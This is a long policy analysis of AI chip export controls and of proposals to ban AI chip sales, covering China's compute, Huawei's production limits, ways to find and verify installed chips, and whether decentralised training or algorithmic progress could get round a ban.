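A colleague at the newsletter started from the compute China's models would need for training and use, and also got about 2.8 million, which would be about 14% of the world total at the end of 2025. The Institute for Progress put China's total at 4.6 million later in 2026, after more chips had arrived.

By ChinaTalk's figures, just over half of China's compute was rented or smuggled. The controls stopped neither practice, but Chinese companies had to pay rental fees or black-market premiums and lacked Nvidia's support when something broke. The controls also seem to have kept China's total compute well below what its companies wanted. According to the Tom's Hardware article on rentals, China's demand for AI chips in 2026 was far above 5 million, while supply was at most 3.5 million. Chinese companies bought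 more than a million gaming and workstation cards to help fill the gap.

It is harder to say how much of the shortfall the controls caused. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese developers are short of money as well as chips. Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion on AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

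Goldman Sachs expected the big American companies to spend about $764 billion in 2026 and their Chinese counterparts $102 billion, a ratio of 7.5 to 1, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026). The American advantage in training compute is larger, about 16 to 1. If money were the only difference, one might expect the two ratios to be similar, so the controls and China's weaker chips may have roughly doubled the gap. This estimate is rough because the spending figures include buildings and power, and Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy the chips they want.

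The gap in model capability is much smaller than the gap in compute. The Institute for Progress puts China about 6.5 months behind. It calculates that a 16-fold advantage in training compute should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese developers recover roughly half of this through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. China rejects the accusation that its companies do this improperly. If the estimate is right, the controls have delayed China by some months but have not stopped Chinese developers from learning from American models over the internet.

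Qian finds in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models months behind American ones, even though commentators in Washington keep saying China is about to catch up. American and British officials tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it well below the newest American models at cybersecurity tasks.

The best Chinese models also seem to have relied on banned chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, looked for numerical traces that different types of chip leave in a model's published weights. He concluded that six leading models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had been trained on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. The developers must have rented them or bought them from smugglers. This is a setback for enforcement, but it also suggests that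 China's top developers didn't think Chinese chips were good enough when they had a choice.

### Huawei's growth and its limits

Critics think the controls will backfire by building up China's own chip industry. Jensen Huang made this argument for years while running Nvidia. In 2025, after Nvidia lost the H20 business, he warned that protecting Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad". Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

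Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will probably make nearly twice as many in 2026. It expects its revenue from them to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). After Nvidia's H20 sales stopped, Huawei became China's largest source of new AI compute, measured by the rated speed of its chips. In 2025, a Huawei executive claimed that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

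Chinese developers are also learning to use these chips, which may matter more in the long run than the sales figures. Each program that engineers adapt to Huawei's software makes it a little easier for other companies to switch from Nvidia. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run some popular models and are beginning to train them. DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027.

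But much of Huawei's growth has depended on foreign parts. When engineers took apart its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, they found logic dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from South Korea. Huawei had built up large stocks of both, some of them by smuggling. Epoch AI estimates what memory will go into the 1.5 million chips of 2026:

| Memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
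| Foreign high-bandwidth memory from stockpiles and 2025 smuggling | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output of computing power could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as all of China produced for it, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

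Huawei's chips are also falling further behind Nvidia's. The Ascend 950 is about half as fast as Nvidia's four-year-old H100, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's by 2027. Huawei makes up for some of this by linking more chips together. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks. This takes more electricity, which China has in abundance.

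Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much power and money that approach takes. It has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s and uses 170 megawatts to run its equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, about two-thirds more than a server of actual H100s would need per chip. The site cost an estimated $6.4 billion and has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the United States.

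These limits come mostly from a different set of controls. The United States and its allies restrict China's access to lithography machines, other chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, which keeps Huawei from making more and better chips. A ban on selling Nvidia's GPUs to China, by contrast, increases demand for Huawei's chips. The Institute for Progress emphasizes this distinction. In an analysis of an earlier proposal to sell Nvidia chips to China, it argued that Huawei can't take over the market because it can't make enough chips even for its customers at home.

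*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), reaches the same conclusion. Even on generous assumptions about Huawei's factories, it projected that Huawei's computing power as a percentage of Nvidia's would fall from 5% in 2025 to 2% in 2027. Epoch AI's later estimate for 2026, which used more information about memory, is close to CFR's prediction of 4%.

Both sides can therefore be partly right. The chip controls have given Huawei loyal customers and a large income to spend on research, but the equipment controls have kept it from fully using that advantage. According to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), Chinese AI companies have too little compute to do everything, so adapting to Huawei's hardware takes time and chips away from their next model. That sacrifice could benefit China in the 2030s if Huawei's plans work, but otherwise China will have fallen behind for nothing.

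Nvidia probably would not have kept its Chinese customers even if Washington had let it sell freely. The United States put Huawei on its trade blacklist in 2019, three years before the chip controls, so Chinese leaders already had good reason to want their own suppliers. They have since turned down the H20 and other American chips that Washington was willing to let them have. In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing wouldn't approve large-scale imports, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Those chips had nearly as much computing power as all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

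## Dealing with the chips already sold

A ban on sales stops the world's stock of AI chips from growing, but the chips already in data centres keep running. The leading developers could continue training and serving models on these chips for years. A government that wants to reduce the compute in use therefore needs a second policy for chips that companies already own, and it has to find those chips first.

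### The size of the installed base

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled during 2025, reaching about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. Its *Data Insights* puts growth in the year to mid-2026 at 2.6-fold. At that rate, the stock would reach about 50 million around the end of 2026.

These figures are rough. Epoch AI counts chips once suppliers have delivered them, but some can't be used until a building or a power connection is ready. For most of its estimates, the top of the range is about twice the bottom. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave the total only as "more than 15 million". Even those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, around twice New York City's average consumption, and the data centres that house them need roughly twice as much power as the chips alone.

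Nine months is a fair doubling time for the computing power of the stock of chips, although the figure, which is often quoted, describes new sales. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The stock is the sum of past sales, so if sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the stock grows at the same rate. Growth of 2.6-fold a year means doubling every 8.7 months.

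### What a year's delay costs

Suppose the stock doubles every nine months. Twelve months ago it was 2^(−12/9) of its present size, or about 40%, so companies bought the other 60% in the past year:

1 − 2^(−12/9) ≈ 0.60

If the amount of compute in place doubles every nine months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/9) ≈ 2.5 in a year, so a government that waits a year before banning sales leaves about 2.5 times as much in place. If a ban at the end of 2026 left 50 million H100-equivalents running, the same ban a year later would leave about 125 million.

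Each month of delay before a ban adds about 8% to the total already sold. The diffusion rule gave companies four months to prepare, and four months of ordinary growth would add about 36%. Buyers who knew a ban was coming would presumably order more than usual.

The ban would still greatly limit the world's compute. After one year the world would have 40% of what it would otherwise have had, and after two years 16%.

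This example assumes that growth is steady, that the ban works completely from its first day, and that no chips wear out. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing, though they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. If the doubling time lengthened to a year, a year's delay would double the stock instead of multiplying it by 2.5.

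The example also counts only arithmetic speed. The world's capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and links, grew 4.6-fold in the same year that compute grew 2.6-fold. A government worried about huge numbers of AI agents therefore has even more reason not to wait than the main example suggests.

### How long the chips would last

Wear would shrink the stock of chips, but slowly at first. Meta reported in 2024 that faulty GPUs and GPU memory had interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model 220 times in 54 days, on a cluster of 16,384 H100s. If every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have been losing about 9% of its chips a year. Many faults need only a restart or a repair, so the real loss was probably lower. Even at 9% a year, half of the chips would still be working after seven years.

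Chips may also fail more often as they age. Epoch AI says their lifespan is disputed, but thinks many chips from 2023 or earlier are still in service. Large cloud companies typically spread the cost of servers over five or six years in their accounts.

The stock of chips is growing so fast that most of it is very new, so a ban would have little effect on the total for some time. If every chip lasted exactly five years, about 84% of the compute would still be running three years after the ban and 60% after four years. That remaining 60% would disappear during the fifth year. Real chips wouldn't all fail at the same age, so the decline would be smoother, but it would still come late.

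Owners would also try to make their chips last. They often replace working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity, but under a ban they couldn't buy newer ones. They could also repair broken servers with parts from others. A government that wanted the stock to shrink sooner could also ban sales of replacement memory and circuit boards.

### Leaving, registering or moving them

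The easiest policy is to leave existing chips in use, as Congress did with machine guns. It needs no inspectors and no compensation. But it favours whoever bought the most before the ban, above all the five American hyperscalers with 71% of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on those companies even more than they do now. If the law also allowed resale, chips would go to the highest bidder, possibly in a country the government wanted to keep them out of.

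A registry would let officials track chips that have already been sold. Owners would have to report each chip's serial number and location, and report again when they moved, sold or scrapped it. This would require a law, an office to run the registry and penalties for false reports, but no new technology. Five companies own 71% of the compute, so their reports would cover most of it. Finding the other 29% would take far more work, because it belongs to smaller cloud companies, universities, businesses and governments in many countries.

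Officials could go further and move chips to monitored sites. MIRI's treaty draft would move smaller clusters and leave large data centres where they are, which is sensible given how much electricity the chips need. Moving a tenth of the chips in Epoch AI's January 2026 count would require sites with about 2 gigawatts of power. Nobody could build such sites within the draft's 120-day deadline, so officials would have to find room in existing data centres or keep many of the chips switched off in storage.

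### Buying or disabling them

A buyback needs a lot of money and a way to set the price. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) cites an estimate that Amazon pays about $4,000 for each Trainium2 chip, or $6,000 per H100-equivalent. It puts the price of Nvidia's H100 at more than $20,000. At those prices, 20 million H100-equivalents would cost between $120 billion and $400 billion, not counting buildings, networking or cooling. By the end of 2026 there would be more than twice as many to buy.

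The price would also depend on whether the government bought the chips before or after banning their sale or use. A sales ban makes chips scarcer and more valuable, so a government that banned sales first and bought chips later would pay more. If it banned their use first, the market price would collapse, but owners would sue over the loss.

A voluntary buyback would mostly attract people with old chips. Australia made its 1996–97 gun buyback compulsory for newly banned weapons, collected about 650,000 of them, and paid for it with a temporary tax. Officials would also have to check the chips' serial numbers and then watch them being destroyed, or the chips could end up back on the market.

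Owners can disable chips by unplugging them, but can also plug them back in. A government that doesn't trust the owner has to remove the chips, seal the servers and check the seals, or destroy the hardware. Switching chips off remotely would be much quicker, but it needs features that existing chips don't have.

Ansari describes one design for such a switch. Engineers would scatter up to 10,000 tiny security blocks across a chip, and each would stop part of the chip from working once its licence ran out. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. Ansari cites estimates that controls of this general kind would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years before enough chips had them.

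That wait matters less if sales continue to some buyers. At the present growth rate, a feature added to every new chip from today would be in 60% of the world's compute after one year and 84% after two. But if a government bans all sales, there are no new chips to add the feature to, so the ban has to rely on tools that work on chips people already own.

### Finding the chips

Most methods of finding chips meet that condition:

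| Method | Works on existing chips? | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Yes | Ready, if officials can demand them |
| Chip registry | Yes, if owners report honestly | Needs a law but no new technology |
| Power use and satellite images | Yes | Ready for large sites, poor for small ones |
| Inspections | Yes | Ready, but limited by staff and access |
| Rewards for informants | Yes | The US Senate has passed a bill |
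| Location verification by signal delay | Yes, on recent Nvidia data-centre chips | In early use |
| Meters and off-switches inside chips | No | Years away |

Sales records are the natural starting point. You et al. show how much outsiders can learn without seeing any invoices. They estimate Nvidia's and AMD's chip sales by dividing revenue by estimated prices. For Amazon, they start from two data centres that hold about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, based on satellite images and company statements, and reason that these are about half of the total.

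The approach works less well for Huawei. The US Commerce Department estimated that the company would make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis expected about 800,000. The lower figure may leave out chips with foreign parts. American officials could settle such a question about Nvidia by ordering it to hand over its records, but they would need China's help to get Huawei's. Even exact records show only the first buyer, and chips often change hands afterwards.

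Cloud companies' billing records show who is renting which chips and for how long. Ansari considers these records usable now, but each company sees only its own customers, and the records don't cover chips a company keeps for its own use.

Satellites and electricity meters can reveal large unreported sites. Epoch AI already tracks the construction of big data centres using satellite images and building permits, and Ansari adds that infrared cameras can detect their heat. Smaller clusters are much harder to spot. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which is less than many supermarkets use. Electricity use alone also doesn't show whether a site is running AI or other heavy computing, such as weather simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often monitoring it would raise false alarms.

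Inspectors can check that a site really has the chips its owner reported, and they don't have to look at every one. If 5% of the chips are missing and an inspector picks 100 serial numbers at random, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is over 99%:

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994

The inspector should read the numbers electronically from the chips, because anyone can print a false label. This method catches an owner who has secretly sold some chips, but it misses chips in a warehouse that isn't on the list. The United States also has few inspectors. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS as extremely short of resources.

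A large hidden cluster needs builders, electricians and engineers, any of whom might report it. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate passed in May 2026, would give informants 10–30% of the fines that result from their information. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, BIS would have 120 days to set up a secure website for tips and 60 days after a credible tip to open an investigation. Employers couldn't punish workers for using the website.

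Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, regard informants as one of the few methods ready to use, and suggest adding staff interviews and ordinary spying. They can't say how well any of these would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A cash reward from the US government may not be enough to persuade people to come forward in a country that imprisons informants.

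If owners keep their chips but must obey limits on training, inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues propose devices that record the data passing between chips and sensors that measure the chips' electricity use. Technicians could add some of these to existing data centres, but researchers still have to solve basic problems, such as how to catch an owner who disguises one calculation as another.

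### Checking a location by signal delay

Location verification depends on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in the hardware, and the server measures how long the exchange took. The chip's greatest possible distance is:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

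No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 6 milliseconds must be within 900 kilometres of it. The chip could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 30 milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in empty space, so the real distance is usually well below the limit.

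An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer. Passing the message through another computer doesn't help a smuggler, because it only adds time. A smuggler could cheat by extracting the chip's secret key and putting it in a device at the approved address, so the scheme is secure only if the key can't be extracted.

A slow reply proves little, since a bad connection might have caused it. The method also needs servers close to the chips. If the chips are supposed to be in a data centre in northern Vietnam, a server in Singapore couldn't rule out that they were in southern China, but one in Hanoi might.

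*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), finds that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, about the price of 25 B300 chips. Engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s, according to Transformer, so it can work on chips already in use.

The IAPS paper recommends combining these checks with a chip registry. A smuggler can disconnect a chip from the internet, and officials will notice that it has stopped responding only if they have a list of the chips that should respond. By the time they notice, the chip may be in China. According to the Israeli news site Ynet, a September 2026 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology rated signal delay the most efficient and economical method but warned that it detects smuggling only after the fact.

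### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia, whose chips make up most of the installed base, had been working on this for at least a year. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that the feature would come first to Blackwell chips, and that Nvidia was exploring ways to support its older Hopper and Ampere chips. In December 2025 Nvidia launched Fleet Intelligence, a program that data-centre owners install to monitor their GPUs. It was optional at that point, and Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that smugglers could decline to use it.

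On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The software lets them prove each GPU's identity and location so that BIS can audit them, according to the Taiwanese report *防走私！輝達加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* from 聯合新聞網. Nvidia also inspects in person, according to Excélsior's *Nvidia vigilará sus chips en el extranjero para evitar contrabando hacia China*.

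Nvidia's monitoring software uses a digital certificate that the company builds into each data-centre GPU. It collects readings such as temperature, power use and network delay, signs them with the certificate and sends them to Nvidia's servers, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, a Vietnamese summary of reporting by The Register. The system has no GPS receiver and can't switch a chip off.

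At the time of the announcement, Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs, or roughly 2% of the number Nvidia will probably ship in 2026. That share should rise quickly now that many foreign customers have to use it.

A total sales ban would weaken this arrangement. Nvidia can insist on tracking because its customers want more chips, and under a total ban it would have none to sell them. It could still refuse software updates and repairs to owners who didn't comply, but a government would probably need to require tracking by law. Chinese owners might refuse anyway. China's internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia about whether such features could give the United States secret access to Chinese systems, which Nvidia denies.

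### The bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would require location verification for exported chips. As introduced in May 2025, it gave the commerce secretary 180 days to start requiring verification before covered chips leave the country or change hands abroad, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Chip companies would also have to report credible signs that their products had been diverted. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026.

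The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other American chip companies, called the bill's requirements unworkable that month. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could build location tracking into its chips but wouldn't commit to it in writing. Nvidia's own announcement in November makes the industry's objection hard to believe.

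By November the Senate had added the bill and two others to its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more control over exports of advanced chips, and the Match Act would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to include all three in the final text. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

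The Chip Security Act would do little about chips already sold. The version introduced in 2025 applies when a chip is exported or transferred abroad, so it doesn't cover a chip that stays in its Malaysian data centre under the same owner. It also doesn't cover chips that never leave the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute. Congress wrote the bill to stop smuggling to China. A government planning a general ban would need to extend it to domestic chips and to those already installed.

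Foster plans a stricter bill for early 2027 that would require chips to work only with a valid licence. If Congress passed it and engineers could make the locks secure, officials could eventually disable smuggled chips as well as detect them. The bill would come too late for the chips companies are installing now.

### Chips that nobody reports

With enough cooperation, governments could probably find most of the world's AI compute within months, because so much of it is in large data centres owned by a few companies. The remainder could still be dangerous. Plan A's target of tracing 98.5% of existing chips would have left 300,000 H100-equivalents untraced at the end of 2025. If the stock reaches 50 million, the untraced 1.5% would be 750,000, more than SpaceXAI was using in December 2025.

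Even 98.5% would be hard to reach. If Epoch AI's middle estimate is right, smuggled chips in China made up about 3% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Inspectors would have to find more than half of those chips, even if every other owner reported honestly. They couldn't do that without the Chinese government's help.

The missing chips would be of little use for training a large model if they were scattered among thousands of owners, but they would matter much more if one government had them. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A expects that the American and Chinese governments could both run secret projects with more compute than any outsider. Each government would also know better than any inspector where its own chips had gone.

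## Whether AI could be built or run without the banned chips

Even if inspectors found every AI chip, they could still fail to stop AI if developers learned to do without new ones. Developers might pool ordinary computers over the internet or find algorithms that need less computing power, and anyone can download models that companies have already published. Chinese-made chips are another substitute, though there are still far too few to replace Nvidia's.

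### Why training needs fast links

To train a model on many computers, a developer usually gives each computer a copy of the model and a different part of the data. At every step, each computer calculates a change to every weight. The computers then average their changes and apply the result, which keeps the copies identical. Each computer's set of changes contains one number per weight, so it is about as big as the model.

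Inside a data centre, fast links make this exchange quick. Over home internet connections it would take days. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's V3 model, which has 671 billion weights. If each number takes up 32 bits and the connection carries 60 million bits per second, the time needed to send one set of changes and receive the average is:

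2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

DeepSeek's training took about 235,000 steps. At eight days each, that comes to about 5,000 years.

Low-communication training makes these exchanges rare. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each computer trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the computers average their changes. This cuts the traffic 500-fold and lowers the model's quality only slightly. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, and quality falls further as the number of copies grows. Going from one copy to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. If that pattern continues, a run with 10,000 copies would need about six times as much computation as the same run in one place.

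Developers also compress what the computers send. The method behind Covenant-72B, the largest training run completed over the internet so far, divides the changes to the model into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. It rounds each number to 2 bits and adds 12 bits to record the number's position. A block therefore takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, or about 146 times fewer. Each computer keeps what it left out and adds most of it to the next exchange, so small changes still count eventually.

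With these methods every participant has to hold the whole model, which rules out most home computers. Some developers instead split the model, so that each machine holds a few layers, does its part of the calculation and passes the result to the next. This suits large models better than small ones, because doubling a model's width doubles the data each machine passes on but quadruples the calculation it does.

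### The largest runs over the internet

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave during training, and an average of 17 participants contributed at a time. They alternated between computing for 20 minutes and exchanging their changes to the model for about 70 seconds, so communication took only about 5% of their time, even over slow connections.

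Engineers usually estimate the computation in a training run as 6 FLOP per weight per token:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI, roughly a thousand times as much.

Covenant-72B is a respectable model for its size. It got 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary data centre and released in 2023, but it did worse than Llama on several other tests. A checkpoint of Consilience, a 40-billion-weight model from another internet project, got 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing among four answers. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI research, describes Covenant-72B as the kind of model people would have enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024, though perhaps "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

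The run is weak evidence that developers could do without the banned chips, because it used them. Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200s. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz puts the cost of renting eight at about $50 an hour and points out that almost nobody can take part on those terms. By Nvidia's specifications, eight B200s have the computing power of about 18 H100s, so a single participant would have exceeded the 16-H100 limit in MIRI's treaty draft.

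Cruz's own project split a model with 100 billion weights across 48 older A100 chips in five American data centres. Training ran about 65% as fast as it would have with all the chips in one building. The developers stopped after two days to save money. By then the model had been trained on only 1.1 billion tokens, so the run tested the method but didn't produce a useful model.

Other projects do include home computers. Pluralis, a company that trains models over the internet, combines gaming cards in people's homes with rented cloud machines, as its *What is Agora?* explains. But volunteers supplied only 8% of the computing power shown on its public dashboard in May 2026, and Pluralis supplied the rest.

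| Model | Date | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 0.01% |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 0.1% |
| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 8 billion | 532 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 0.005% |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 0.0001% |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62 billion | 5 × 10²¹ | 0.001% |

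The methods are still improving. *SPICE* (2026) found that computers on slow connections train a better model if each sends fewer numbers to more of the others. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026), each machine trains one slice of a model without waiting for the rest and needs only a few gigabytes of memory. Toth and Oprisa have tried this only on very small models, and in their simulations quality dropped sharply when fewer than about 60% of the machines reported in time.

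### How large such a network could get

The computation used in the biggest AI training runs spread across the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold a year for the biggest runs in data centres. Epoch AI calculates that internet runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. It doubts this will happen, because the projects would have trouble finding enough machines.

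Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulates how proteins move. At its peak it could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, or 4% of the computation used to train Grok 4, and even that is optimistic because protein simulation is a different kind of work from AI training. Epoch AI also compares volunteer computing with Bitcoin, whose miners own about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI hardware could pay for a training run several times as large as Grok 4's. Folding@home is the better guide to what a network could do under a sales ban, because mining machines can't train AI and the ban would prevent the network from buying $30 billion of AI chips.

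Phones and laptops are far more numerous but much weaker. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's designers estimate that training one frontier model would take about 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, or hundreds of millions of devices. Scott Alexander finds it barely conceivable that the Chinese government could enlist that many, and he doesn't think it could do so in secret. The risk would grow if the world made many more devices. At present growth rates, the total computing power of consumer hardware will double by the mid-2030s. If it seemed likely to double sooner, Plan A would limit production with tradable permits or require phone and laptop chips to be made incapable of training AI.

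Aarne and Petrie think that training very powerful models on large numbers of home computers is "unlikely to ever be feasible". They mean powerful by the standards of the time, so a network of home computers might still reproduce an older model.

A warehouse full of gaming cards is a more realistic threat than a network of phones. thu-pacman's *Puro-2B-Base* describes a model with 2 billion weights that a research group trained from scratch on RTX 5090s, using $6,891 worth of computing time. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2026) presents software for training models of up to 32 billion weights on such cards. Training Grok 4 took about 30,000 times as much computation as training Puro-2B. In theory, about 230,000 RTX 5090s running at 30% of their top speed could do that much in 100 days, before any loss from slow links. Chinese companies have bought more than a million gaming and workstation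 cards, so acquiring that many is conceivable. But together they would draw over 130 megawatts, making them about as hard to hide as an AI data centre.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* notes that OpenAI and Google have already trained models across several data centres. After a sales ban, a leading developer could use low-communication training to combine ageing chips from many sites in one large run. It would still need the chips, because these methods don't reduce the amount of compute required. They could also make it easier to divide a training run into parts that each stay below a legal limit.

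### How fast the need for compute falls

Better algorithms reduce the compute that developers need. Researchers measure this by how much less computation it takes to reach the same ability a year later. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a 2024 estimate that the need falls 2.8-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the yearly reduction at about threefold, counting better data as well as better training techniques.

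Some older estimates show faster progress because they include cheaper chips. CNAS once projected that the cost of training a model of a given ability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues get nearly the same rate by multiplying 2.8 by a 1.4-fold yearly improvement in hardware. A ban on new chips would remove the hardware improvement, leaving roughly threefold a year.

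Suppose that some ability now takes a three-month training run on 100,000 H100s. After three years of threefold progress, the number of chips needed for the same run is:

100,000 ÷ 3³ = 100,000 ÷ 27 ≈ 3,700

After five years it would be about 410. After eight years it would be 15, few enough to stay within MIRI's limit.

These numbers could easily be wrong, since threefold is an average and progress comes in jumps. The first reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem before answering, reduced the computing power needed by much more than most new techniques do. Some inventions also help large training runs more than small ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A small group might therefore gain less than threefold a year from large companies' discoveries.

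The cost of running a finished model at a fixed level of performance has fallen even faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the task, according to Epoch AI. Chips sold before a ban could therefore serve more users every year.

### Whether progress would slow under a ban

Researchers need chips to find better algorithms, so a ban would probably slow their progress. Ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones, so researchers test them by training larger models. This testing is a major reason AI companies spend most of their computing budget on experiments. Epoch AI also points out that the Transformer, reasoning models and the scaling laws that predict how models improve with size all came from OpenAI or Google, which had more compute than almost anyone.

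The main counterexample is DeepSeek, which had far fewer chips than its American rivals and invented several widely used ways to save computation. Having few chips gives researchers a reason to look for such savings. It also means they lose less money when a risky idea fails, because a small company's training run costs less than a large company's.

Followers may need fewer experiments because they can copy what works, but Epoch AI considers the evidence inconclusive. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. However, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI both used much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. MiniMax devoted a larger share to training, as expected of a follower, but Zhipu did not.

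Under a ban, companies could still run more experiments on their existing chips by serving fewer customers, and could use their AI models to help with the research. But the number of experiments would no longer grow as fast as now. If good ideas get harder to find, progress would then slow, and followers would have fewer new ideas to copy. Nobody has tested how much progress would slow, but it seems plausible that computing requirements would fall twofold a year instead of threefold. A 27-fold fall would then take almost five years instead of three.

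### Whether small developers catch up

Gundlach and colleagues argue that developers with small budgets will nearly catch up with the best even if the leaders keep buying more chips. They measure a model's quality by its loss, which is high when the model is bad at predicting the next token in a text. Loss falls as the computation used in training, C, increases:

loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 represents the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. Halving the rest takes about 87 times as much computation.

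They compare a developer who can spend only $1,000 on a training run with a leader who multiplies its spending by 3.6 every year. Both benefit from better algorithms and chips. By their formulas, the difference in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years and falls to 0.09 after ten, although by then the leader is spending over 300,000 times as much. If this is right, a ban would delay advanced AI for less time than its supporters hope, because people with a few leftover chips would end up with models almost as good as the best.

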